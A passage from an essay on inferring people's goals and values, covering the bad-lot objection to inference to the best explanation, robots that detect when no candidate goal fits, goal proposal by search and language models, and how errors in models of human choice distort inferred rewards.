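An obvious repair is to add the hypothesis that all the other candidates are false, so that the list has to contain the truth. Peter Lipton made a proposal along these lines, but such a catch-all hypothesis is a poor explanation because it is so unspecific. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén imagines someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A break-in explains all this, so it would easily beat the hypothesis that there was no break-in, which explains none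 of it. But any other story that accounts for the mess would beat its own negation just as easily, so the comparison doesn't test any of them.

A value learner can do better than this if its designers specify what the catch-all predicts. For the robot, the catch-all could predict random movement. If it starts with a prior of 0.1 and each of the two goals with 0.45, its probability rises to 0.43 after one correction and to 0.82 after a second like it, which gives the robot good reason to stop and ask.

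The random catch-all can fail because people with an unlisted goal don't move at random. Someone who wants to keep the cup away from her sleeve will push it in the same direction every time. The catch-all will beat goals that predict her pushes badly, but it can lose to a wrong goal that happens to predict them fairly well.

### Good enough, or only better?

Alan Musgrave and Lipton proposed a stricter rule, under which people may infer the best explanation only if it is also good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has supplied a criterion for "good enough", though it also cites some evidence that people follow such a rule at least sometimes. A candidate goal should at least predict the person's actions better than chance, and both of the robot's candidates fail that test.

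Passing the "good enough" test proves much less. Dellsén observes that scientists have often accepted a theory and later dropped it for a new and better one. They must have thought the first theory good enough to accept. The same can happen with Miriam's flu jab. "She hates being ill" predicts her jabs well, so a learner that had never considered her grandmother would accept that explanation as good enough.

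Theo Kuipers weakens the conclusion instead. On his rule, someone who finds the best explanation on a list may infer only that it is closer to the truth than the others. This avoids the objection, because it no longer matters whether the list contains the truth. But Dellsén thinks this weaker conclusion often gives people too little to act on. Governments make climate policy because the theory of human-caused warming is almost certainly true, or close enough, not because it is better than the other available theories.

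An assistant buying something for Ben is in the same position as the governments. Even if "he wants tuna" is closer to the truth than "he wants anchovies", he may still have no use for a can of tuna. But knowing which guess is closer is enough when the assistant only has to choose a question. It can ask whether he meant to take tuna, and he can answer that he wants something for a sandwich and doesn't mind what.

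### Denying that there is a problem

Other philosophers say that inference to the best explanation needs no repair. Jonah Schupbach argues that van Fraassen blames a form of inference for what people put into it. A valid argument can also lead to a false conclusion if it starts from false premises, but we don't consider that a flaw in logic.

Dellsén replies with an example in which the likely cause, a mouse, is not among the explanations considered. I hear scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and my cheese disappears. I can think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. Both premises of the inference to a prank are true, since I did hear the noises and a prank is the best explanation I have thought of. The conclusion is still very unlikely. A valid deductive argument can't go from true premises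 to an unlikely conclusion, so the comparison with deduction fails.

I think Dellsén has the better argument, but for value learning it hardly matters who is right. If Schupbach is right, whoever wrote the list of goals is at fault, but Ben still gets the wrong fish. Davey argues in *There Are No Bad Lots* that the objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of inference to the best explanation. Even then, a designer would have to find a well-formulated version and program it.

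Lipton's cleverer defence was that people can rank theories reliably only if most of their background beliefs are true, and they must have thought of those beliefs earlier. So anyone good at ranking theories must also be good at thinking of true ones. Dellsén answers that a ranking can be sensible given false background beliefs. Geologists once ranked fixed continents above Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift because the geophysics they accepted ruled out the rapid drift he proposed. They reversed the ranking when the geophysics changed. The link between ranking theories well and thinking of true ones is weaker still for a machine, since engineers can give it an excellent method for ranking goals but only two goals to rank.

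In *Explanatory Consolidation*, Dellsén holds that an explanation becomes good enough gradually, as evidence for it builds up and as people keep trying and failing to think of a better one. This standard suits goals well when the person makes many choices in varied circumstances. An assistant that has seen Ben shop for a year, and has looked for other reasons for his purchases without finding any, can reasonably act on the reason it has. A learner with a fixed list of candidate goals could watch him for ten years and still not meet the standard, because it has never tried to think of any others. The standard is also hard to meet for what Ben wants for the oceans, because he makes hardly any choices that would provide evidence about it.

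### Detecting that no candidate fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that checks whether any of its candidate goals explains what a person does. In the opening example, a person wants a robot arm to carry cups close to the table. None of the robot's candidate goals mentions height above the table, so when she pushes the arm down, the push looks like a mistake under every candidate.

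The researchers infer the person's goal together with β, the number in the Boltzmann choice model that measures how closely people follow their goals. Designers usually fix β in advance. If the person has one of the listed goals, her movements should look fairly efficient for that goal, and β will come out high. β will come out low for every candidate if she has some other goal, because her movements will look aimless under all of them. The researchers call β the robot's "situational confidence".

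The earlier example shows the effect. Let the robot consider two values of β, its usual value and zero. At zero every movement is equally likely, so both goals give the correction a probability of 0.1. If the four combinations of goal and β start out equally probable, these are the results:

| Goal | β | Probability of the correction | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Usual | 0.02 | 0.09 |
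| Second | Usual | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| First | Zero | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Second | Zero | 0.1 | 0.43 |

The probability that β is zero is now 0.87. The two goals have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, close to where they started, so the robot has learned almost nothing from a push it can't explain. This result is much better than 0.67 and 0.33. A designer can then have the robot stop and ask, or ignore the push and carry on.

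Calculating every combination takes too long while someone is pushing on the arm, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)].

Here u is the person's push, and u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features the robot knows about by the same amount. k is the number of directions in which she can push, and λ is how much she is assumed to mind the effort. A push straight down is close to the gentlest way of lowering the cup, so the denominator is small and β is large. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, nearly all her effort looks wasted and β is small. The robot compares β with values from earlier sessions in which the researchers knew what people were trying to correct. It uses the comparison to estimate the probability that the push concerns a feature it knows about, and the lower that probability, the less it learns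 from the push.

Without this check, a robot can learn things nobody taught it. In one demonstration, the robot's candidate goals cover height above the table but not the angle of the cup, and a person keeps turning the cup upright. When β is fixed, the robot interprets each turn as a correction about height, and its arm begins to swing up and down. Inferring β keeps the arm's path smooth, but the robot doesn't learn to hold the cup upright in either case.

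The user study had four tasks and 12 participants, none of whom had used the robot before. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In each pair, the robot knew about the relevant feature in one task but not the other. The researchers knew the true goal because they showed participants which path to teach. They measured regret as the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the right path.

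When the robot lacked the relevant feature, inferring β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the methods were equal). When the robot had the feature, inferring β made no measurable difference (p = 0.9991). In a survey, participants said that the robot that inferred β made fewer unwanted changes (p = 0.0046), but not that it understood them better (p = 0.46) or completed the task better (p = 0.35). This makes sense, because a robot that ignores what it can't explain avoids new mistakes but gets no closer to the person's goal.

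### When a wrong goal fits fairly well

In another test, twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidate goals covered efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which was not among the candidates, the robot correctly had low confidence in every candidate.

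In the next test, people started from a different place. Some of the paths that kept the coffee away from the person now also kept it away from the laptop. From those paths, the robot concluded with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. Other people took a short route that passed close to the laptop, and the robot had low confidence when it learned from their paths. With all 12 paths together, its confidence in the laptop goal was lower than when people really were protecting the laptop, but that goal still ranked slightly ahead.

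Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps their biggest limitation, and they expect it to get worse with longer lists of candidates. A longer list is less likely to omit the true goal, but if it does, it is more likely to include a wrong goal that explains the behaviour well enough to be mistaken for the true one, pursued a little clumsily. Their remedy is more varied evidence, because a wrong goal that fits one path will seldom fit them all. A low β can mean that the true goal is missing, but it can also mean that the robot has the right goal and a wrong model of how people move.

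### Thinking of goals as they are needed

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot switch to a richer set of candidates when none of its current ones is good enough, but somebody still has to write that set. People can guess each other's goals without a prewritten set. A person who sees a friend get up and walk to the kitchen thinks at once of a snack or a cup of tea, without running through everything anyone has ever wanted from a kitchen.

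Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, turned this observation into an algorithm. It extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the method described earlier for inferring goals from a fixed list. They tested it on Block Words, the block-stacking task used with that method, but now the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. After every move, the program does the following:

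1. It proposes a few new words. It looks first at the tower that has just changed and, if the letters look like part of a word, completes them using statistics about which letters tend to go together. If they don't, it considers whether the stacker was trying to reach a block underneath.
2. For each new word, it works out how a roughly rational stacker would have gone about spelling it from the start.
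3. It gives the word a weight, which is the word's prior probability multiplied by the probability of all the moves so far, and divided by the chance that step 1 would propose that word.
4. It updates the weights of the words it already had, according to how well each one predicted the latest move.
5. It draws a small number of words from the whole collection, favouring those with large weights, and drops the rest.
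6. It merges any duplicates.

Suppose the letters "ink" are already stacked and "pink" comes to mind. If the stacker then puts a "t" on top of the unused "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because spelling it would require taking the "t" off. A program that only looked for words to complete "ink" would still propose "pink".

The division in step 3 keeps the program from treating a word as more probable just because step 1 proposes it often. Suppose "pink" is twice as common as "sink", but step 1 proposes it ten times as often. Before the program accounts for the moves, each proposed "sink" gets five times the weight of each "pink", so on average the total weights of the two words keep the two-to-one ratio of their priors.

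### How people guessed

To compare the program with people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 Americans and prepared 16 scenarios. Each person saw eight, typed as many guesses as they liked at several points, and could delete guesses that no longer seemed likely. The blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario. There were four conditions. In the first, completing the visible letters was enough. In the second, some obvious completions made no sense given the moves. The third had misleading starts, and the fourth had long or uncommon words such as "chump" and "banish".

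The researchers measured how far each method's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many words it kept. Exact Bayesian inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and completing letters without checking the moves scored 0.30 to 0.32. The guesses of two groups of people overlapped at 0.44. These differences are small. More interestingly, the program resembled people most when it kept only two words at a time.

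In one scenario with the word "stake", the stacker put an "m" on an "f". People, the program and exact inference all then gave "make" and "fake" a lower probability than "take". The method that completes letters did not. So people check their guesses against what a sensible stacker would do.

The misleading starts show the drawback of keeping so few candidates. In the scenario for "mother", the early moves were only preparation but happened to suggest other words. At the eighth step, people still favoured "atom" and "custom", and so did the program when it kept only two words. Exact inference had left more possibilities open from the beginning. The program mostly avoided this mistake when it kept more words, and so proposed more new ones after each move. A designer who wants a machine to infer goals well, and doesn't mind whether it resembles a person, should therefore have it keep more candidates.

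Checking the moves also made the guesses more accurate. With the same method of proposing words, the program gave the true word an average probability of 0.15 to 0.18 when it checked the moves, compared with 0.13 to 0.14 when it used the proposals alone. The higher figures are respectable given that there were hundreds of possible words.

This only partly answers van Fraassen. Nobody had to list the candidates for each puzzle, but every true goal was a word in the program's dictionary, and no such dictionary exists for people's goals in a kitchen or a career. If the stacker were spelling her daughter's Welsh name, the program would keep proposing English words, and their weights would still add up to one. It would need something like Bobu's check to detect that none of them fits.

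### Goals from conversation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to replace the letter statistics with knowledge drawn from large language models, which are trained on text about far more goals than anyone could list. A language model can also base its proposals on what a person says. Suppose Ben takes the anchovies and remarks that his sister is cooking on Saturday. A list of "wants anchovies" and "misread the label" omits the possibility that the anchovies are for her recipe, but a language model can easily suggest it.

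The new goal must still be compared with the old ones. On the earlier figures, the probability that Ben wants anchovies for himself and takes them is 0.095, and the probability that he wants tuna and takes anchovies by mistake is 0.045. Suppose the probability that he takes them for his sister is 0.01, and that he would make the remark one time in five if he were shopping for her and one time in a hundred otherwise. Multiplying each probability by the chance of the remark gives 0.00095, 0.00045 and 0.002, so his sister's recipe is now the most likely explanation, with a probability of 0.59.

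The 0.01 has to be the probability the assistant would have given this goal *before* Ben spoke. A language model that thinks of the recipe because of the remark may find it obvious and give it a prior of 0.1. The remark then counts twice, once in suggesting the goal and once in supporting it, and the probability rises to 0.93. A goal made up to fit a conversation will usually fit it, so what Ben says or does next is a better test. A goal stated in plain words is also easy to check, because the assistant can ask Ben whether the anchovies are for his sister, and he can correct it if they aren't.

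### How well do language models explain?

All this relies on language models to think of good explanations and give up bad ones. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) tests both abilities, as well as the ability to choose among supplied explanations. It combines 27 sets of problems from ten fields, including medicine, everyday stories and computer security. *Wiring the "Why"*, an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, covers more than 60 papers on abduction in language models. It also compares thinking of explanations with choosing them, but only on problems that supply all the evidence at once.

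The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the tasks, each with 50 problems. In the first, the model chooses the better explanation of what happened between two events in a short story. In the second, it questions a simulated examiner about a patient and gives a diagnosis. In the third, it reads evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and names the group responsible.

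| Model | Choosing an explanation | Diagnosing by asking | Naming the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 88.0 | 52 | 30 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.0 | 58 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91.3 | 48 | 26 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 90.0 | 40 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.0 | 22 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0 | 18 | 8 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 71.3 | 28 | 10 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 65.3 | 8 | 0 |

Choosing an explanation is much easier than thinking of one. On the short stories, the systems average 84.5% when they choose an explanation and 38.2% when they write their own. On a set of questions about causes and effects, the figures are 82.8% and 47.5%. The gap is partly due to the scoring. Guessing gets half the two-way choices right, while another language model marks written explanations against a reference answer and may reject a good one that nobody expected. Even so, these results count against Lipton's claim that whoever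 ranks explanations well must also be good at thinking of them.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning first doesn't reliably help it come up with ideas. It helped a lot when the answer followed from a chain of facts, but on one set of problems about proposing scientific mechanisms, GPT-5.6-Luna's score fell from 76.7% to 64.7%.

The models also rarely changed their answers. Salimi and colleagues ran 400 cases of the cyberattack task, and in 78.5% of them the model named the same group after every instalment. The model went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven cases, and from right to wrong in two. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed its answer in 48% of its cases and was never right. The researchers conclude that the models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence.

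That may be so, but a bad lot of candidates would produce the same behavior. A model that doesn't know a certain group of hackers, or doesn't think of it, can't switch to it whatever the evidence. Repeating the test with a list of all the groups would help tell the two explanations apart. The researchers also turned off the models' built-in reasoning for this task, or kept it to a minimum, and ran each case once. Stronger models than these eight exist, and they may revise their answers more readily.

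Asking questions didn't keep the models looking for other explanations for long either. The share of Gemini-3.8-Flash's questions and other actions that were relevant to the right answer fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last, and GPT-5.6-Luna's fell from 37% to 18%. Part of this drop occurs because the hard cases take the most steps. The final answer was more often correct when the first question was relevant.

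None of these tasks was about what a person wants, and an assistant has an advantage over a detective, because Ben usually knows why he took the can and can be asked. Still, the results suggest that a language model can propose goals, and should do so again after each new piece of evidence, while a separate program tracks their probabilities and checks whether any goal predicts Ben's behaviour better than chance. If none does, the assistant should ask Ben what the fish is for instead of offering him a choice between anchovies and tuna.

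## How much harm does a wrong model of human choice do?

A learner can consider the right goal and still reject it because it is wrong about how people pursue their goals. In a 2017 essay, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A learner that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. They point out that a learner that includes the real goal can predict her behaviour less well than this if it makes two small mistakes about how she works towards it.

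The mistake shows up when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the first learner predicts that she will ignore it and carry on with the boring task.

The details of her work might reveal that she is working towards something, since people with a goal skip the steps that don't matter to it. Steinhardt and Evans take this possibility seriously, but a more accurate theory of what lies behind the data doesn't always predict the data better. As a precedent, they mention that linguists believe sentences have a tree-like structure, yet the models that best predicted the next word treated text as a simple sequence.

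### Alice leaves it to the last day

Steinhardt and Evans describe several things a learner can get wrong about a person:

- **What she could have done.** If a learner doesn't know that the lift is broken, it may conclude that she likes stairs.
- **What she knew.** Someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew this may infer that she wanted a walk.
- **What she was planning.** A website may record that a student reads course notes every night, but not that she later passes the exam and gets a job.

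Human biases add to these problems. In the main example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious job, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. People often put off work they care about, and hyperbolic discounting can explain why.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice values doing the work at −1 and the finished paper at 5. The reward comes three days after she does the work, and she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Working today is then worth −1 + 5/4 = 0.25, but working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 5/5 = 0.5, so she waits. The calculation is the same each day until the ninth, when she can't put the work off any longer. She then works, because 0.25 is better than nothing.

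Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on Alice's nine days of behavior. One assumed that she acts optimally apart from random slips. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her caring less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she finished the work, its estimate returned almost to its starting point, because it now attributed all nine days to random slips. The other learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. An assistant that relied on the first learner might have taken the paper off her to-do list on day seven.

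### How small errors can stay small

Alice's first learner had a badly wrong model. Designers can hope to do better, but no model of human choice will be perfect, so they need to know how much a small error matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure a model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero for a perfect model. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to the probability the model gives it, weighted by how often the person really takes each action.

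The discouraging result is that when people choose along a continuous scale, such as a heating dial, a model that is nearly right can still lead a learner to the wrong conclusion about what they want. Suppose the model is right except that people who like the cold choose settings in a tiny sliver at the hot end a billion times as often as it predicts. If the sliver is a trillionth of the dial wide, they land in it about once in a thousand tries, and the KL divergence between their behavior and the model's predictions is only about 0.02. But if the learner sees one of those settings, it concludes that the person likes heat.

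Hong and colleagues prove that for any such task, any model and any set of observations, some person with a quirk like this exists. Her behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model, and the squared error in the inferred reward will still be more than half the largest possible. But the quirk has to coincide exactly with the observations, which the person would hardly ever produce. Hong and colleagues think the case is unlikely to arise in practice.

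Their encouraging result is a limit on the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)].

Here θ\* is the list of numbers that describes the person's true reward, and θ̃ is the list the learner infers. On the right, π\* is how the person behaves given her true reward, and π̃ is how the model expects someone with that reward to behave. The learner's squared error is at most proportional to the model's error. (Because the error is squared, halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 30%.)

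The result requires two conditions. The first is that a single reward fits the observations best, which rules out the ambiguities caused by shaping. The second, called strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as the number c requires. Once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it therefore can't become more likely again as θ rises further.

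That can fail, even though it seems natural. Suppose one restaurant serves very mild and very hot curries, and the one next door serves medium. As a person's taste for spice increases, she goes from the first restaurant to the second and then back to the first. A learner that observes her in the first restaurant can't infer whether she likes very mild or very hot curries. Hong and colleagues give a similar example in a small grid, where moving up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

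The jam shelf satisfies the condition. Let θ be how much more the shopper values strawberry jam than plum, and suppose it lies between −1 and 1. With the Boltzmann choice model and β at 1, c is about 0.2, so 2/c is about 10. If θ is really 1, the model predicts that she takes strawberry 73% of the time. Suppose she takes it only 70% of the time, because the plum jam is easier to reach. The KL divergence is 0.0024, so the squared error should be no more than about 0.025. The learner infers that θ is 0.85, which gives a squared error of 0.023.

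But if θ could be as large as 5, 2/c would rise to about 300. People with strong preferences take the same jar nearly every time, so a small change in their behaviour can greatly change how strong the preference seems.

### Trying it on simulated and real players

Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a model of human choice affect the values inferred with it. In small grids, an agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer square worth 1, and moves went astray 30% of the time. Some agents underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. The learner had to infer what the goal was worth using a model that left out these biases. Its error grew with the divergence between the model and the agent, but small divergences led to small errors. The researchers found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the learner inferred where players were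 trying to land a spacecraft, including players who misjudged their engines and players who were still learning the game.

They then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human. For the learner's model of the human, they mixed this program with a near-perfect player in various proportions. The learner inferred the landing place more accurately as the human program's share of the mixture increased.

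This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers improved each model by adding some of the right answer to it, which a psychologist improving a model of human choice doesn't have. She may correct one bias and leave another that used to cancel it out, so that her model predicts people better overall but leads to worse inferences about what they want. The theorem doesn't rule this out either, because its upper limit on the error can fall while the error itself rises.

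### Which models tolerate which mistakes

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic, partly because they measure error differently. They object that the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards is a poor guide to decisions. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for strawberry jam are almost equal but represent opposite preferences. Their measure is 0 when two lists of rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when the lists are unrelated.

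A model of choice is robust to a particular mistake if, despite that mistake, every reward a learner could infer with it lies within some small distance ε of the true one. The inferred reward must also be within ε of the true one when there is no mistake, and the person must never do anything the model rules out.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows which common models pass this test when the learner has to rank all policies correctly. The assumption that people act optimally tolerates no mistakes. The Boltzmann model tolerates any wrong value of β, but no other mistake. A wrong β only makes the shopper's preferences look stronger or weaker than they are, so the learner still ranks the jams correctly. The causal form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning likewise tolerates only a mistake about how random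 people are.

A learner that only needs to find the best policy can tolerate more error in its model of human choice. The Boltzmann model then works for anyone who takes every action some of the time and the best action most often. That includes many kinds of careless people, but not Ruth in the morning tea example.

### Why Hana saves so little

The models do much worse when the learner is wrong about how much a person discounts the future. Suppose Hana has some money left over each month. Spending it is worth 4 to her. Saving it is worth γC, where C is the value of the comfort it will bring her later and γ is a discount factor for the long wait. She saves in 27% of months, which under the Boltzmann model with β = 1 implies that saving is worth 3 to her now.

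One explanation is that she discounts the future heavily, with a γ of 0.5, and that later comfort is worth 6 to her before discounting, which is more than spending. The other is that her γ is 0.9 and she cares little for later comfort, which is worth only 3.3 to her. Her choices fit both explanations equally well. Suppose a savings scheme now offers the same comfort without the wait. If the first explanation is right, she should take it, but a learner that assumes the second will advise her to spend. Economists can't tell the learner which γ to use, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

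In this example, a small error about γ leads to a small error about Hana. If γ is really 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.51, it infers that C is 5.9 instead of 6. But the learner also assumed that Hana has no feelings about the act of saving itself. Without that assumption, it could infer that she values paying money in at 300 and what it will bring her later at −582. With γ at 0.51, saving is still worth 300 − 297 = 3, so this strange reward also fits her behaviour. With γ at its true value of 0.5, the same reward makes saving worth 300 − 291 = 9, and the assistant would conclude that she ought to save nearly every month.

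Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in any environment where actions make a difference. However small the error in γ, there is a pair of rewards for which the learner's mistake is close to 0.5 or larger on their scale. The proof uses the reward shaping described earlier, which moves reward between now and later so that the changes cancel. They cancel exactly at only one discount factor, and if the amounts moved are large enough, the remainder at any other discount factor outweighs the rest of the reward.

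Wrong beliefs about the environment cause the same problem. Suppose a man thinks a pavement is icy, and that if he steps right he is equally likely to go straight right, slide diagonally up or slide diagonally down. One possible reward function gives him 1 for any movement to the right. A second gives him −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. If both reverse these values for steps to the left, he will behave the same way under either one as long as he thinks there is ice. On a pavement he knows is dry, he would go right under the first and left under the second. A learner that misjudges what he believes about the ice can therefore infer the opposite of his actual preference.

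### Two theories that can both be right

The limit that Hong and colleagues give on the harm done by a wrong discount factor is too loose to conflict with these results, although the two appear to contradict each other. The limit grows with the largest reward a person could have, so it becomes useless if Hana's feelings can run into the hundreds. Even with a top reward of only 3, in a grid with five actions, mistaking a discount factor of 0.97 for 0.98 gives a limit of 500 on the KL divergence, which guarantees nothing in practice. The errors in the experiments were small, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

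Skalse and Abate consider the worst case. A single pair of rewards can make a model fail their test, even if nobody has ever had such values. They accept that a learner might avoid some of these failures by considering fewer rewards, as long as the true one is still among them. In Hana's case, it would be enough to rule out huge feelings that nearly cancel out. That rule is reasonable for savings, but a learner that applied it to marathon runners would misunderstand them, because they hate much of the training and love having finished.

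Their measure also makes some harmless mistakes look serious. A shopper who barely prefers strawberry takes it 50.2% of the time, and one who barely prefers plum takes strawberry 49.8% of the time. Confusing the two shoppers counts as the largest possible error because they rank the jams in opposite orders, even though neither would much mind getting the other jam. Skalse and Abate agree that this case alone is not very worrying, but they prove that the problem persists when all the rewards considered have a fixed, larger size.

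### Mistakes that give people away

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that human irrationality can help the learner as well as hinder it. If a shopper always takes the jam she prefers, the learner can infer only the order of her preferences. If she makes Boltzmann-style mistakes, she makes fewer of them the more she prefers strawberry, so the learner can also infer how strong her preference is.

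Chan and colleagues simulated people with many biases, including optimism, short-sightedness, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. They gave each learner an exact model of its person's bias. In small random environments, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the learner inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational person.

They saw the same effect in a driving simulator, where a learner had to work out which of four rewards a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake, but only if they cared a lot about speed. The learner typically gave the true reward a probability of about 0.5 after watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, and 0.25, which is no better than guessing,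 after watching one who planned seven.

The benefit depends on the learner knowing about the bias. When the learner used the Boltzmann model for people with other biases, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. A model with the right kind of bias often beat the Boltzmann model, even when it had the strength wrong. For short-sighted people, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness improved on the Boltzmann model. These results are more encouraging for designers than the worst-case theorems, because psychologists know a good deal about which biases people have and much less about how strong each one is in a given person.

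### Was that a lesson?

People who know that a machine is learning from them may act differently to teach it. Suppose Ben either insists on tuna in oil or doesn't mind whether it comes in oil or brine, and the assistant thinks these equally likely. He takes a can in oil. If he is simply shopping, a man who doesn't mind would take oil half the time, so the probability that he insists on oil is two thirds. If he is teaching, a man who didn't mind would have taken brine to make that clear, so the assistant can be certain that he insists on oil.

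Mistaking ordinary shopping for a lesson is worse than the reverse. An assistant that makes this mistake will be certain of its conclusion and wrong a third of the time, whereas one that mistakes a lesson for ordinary shopping will favor the right conclusion but with too little confidence.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan (2019) prove a general version of this for cases where the person and the machine have the same objective. If a learner interprets all behaviour literally, a person who chooses her actions to teach it will get results at least as good as one who doesn't. When the person isn't teaching, the literal learner does at least as well as one that assumes she is, because it interprets her correctly. So wrongly assuming that a person isn't teaching leads to results at least as good as wrongly assuming that she is. Their experiments with human data supported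 this result. A designer who doesn't know whether people are teaching should therefore start with the literal interpretation. Two models may be about equally accurate and still differ in how much harm they do when they are wrong.

### Do better models bring better values?

Whether a better model of human choice leads to more accurate conclusions about what people want depends on what "better" means. In the theorem of Hong and colleagues, a better model predicts more accurately what a person will do *given her true reward*. Improvements of that kind should usually help. But researchers working with real people usually measure how well a model predicts behaviour when paired with whatever reward fits best. The experiment by Shah and colleagues showed that a model can do well on that measure and still be badly wrong about what people want.

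To measure how accurately they have inferred people's goals, researchers must already know those goals, so Chan and colleagues used simulated people. They point out that asking real people about their rewards would not be enough, because biases may affect the answers too.

Tests with real people are often missing or small. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from people's preferences, in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tried on anyone but their authors. In its own study, eight participants rated clips of behaviour in simulated tasks whose true scores the researchers knew. The participants used the rating scale very unevenly, and some put only one clip in certain categories. A learner that assumes everyone uses the scale the same way would misread their ratings. The study did not test whether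 more accurate models of human choice lead to more accurate rewards.

The way people choose also changes over time, so a model that fits someone's first week with a new savings app may be wrong by the tenth week. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that several well-known attempts to model human error assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed.

A savings game could provide better evidence. Researchers would pay players, sometimes immediately and sometimes weeks later, under rules that the players understand but the learners aren't given. Several teams would use one group of players to build models of how people choose, then use those models to infer the payment rules from the choices of a separate group. The researchers would compare how well each model predicts players' choices when given the rules with how well it infers the rules when not given them.

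If the models rank in roughly the same order on both, work on human psychology is a dependable way to improve value learning. The researchers should then change the delays and check whether the inferred rules still lead to good advice, since Skalse and Abate's results suggest that a model that looked accurate is most likely to fail under such a change. They should also pay some players in something other than money, such as time off, because a model that works only for cash would be of little help to Alice.

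## Is there a fact about a person's values for the explanation to find?

The savings game would have a right answer because the researchers would have written the payment rules, but nobody has written down what Alice values. When biologists argued about heredity in the nineteenth century, chromosomes already existed, whether or not anyone had thought of them. A learner that looks for the goals behind Alice's choices assumes, perhaps wrongly, that she has goals in something like the way her cells have chromosomes.

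When the evidence underdetermines a choice between hypotheses, one of them may still be true. Philosophers use "indeterminacy" for the more radical case where there is no fact about which is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* illustrates this with an example from W. V. O. Quine. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai". A translator could take this to mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and since the two always appear together, the speaker's reactions to rabbits fit both. Quine concludes that there is no fact about which one the speaker means.

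If the evidence merely underdetermines Alice's values, a learner can be wrong about them and should look for better evidence. If her values are indeterminate, several interpretations of them are equally correct, and the designer needs a reason other than correctness to act on one of them.

### Finding out what Karl wants

The philosopher David Lewis posed the problem in his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation". An interpreter knows every physical fact about an ordinary man named Karl, including how he is built and how he has moved, but nothing about what he thinks, wants or means. The interpreter has to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from these physical facts.

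Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* sets out two principles that Lewis proposed for this. The first, Rationalisation, says that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good idea. In decision-theoretic terms, no other action open to him should have a higher expected utility.

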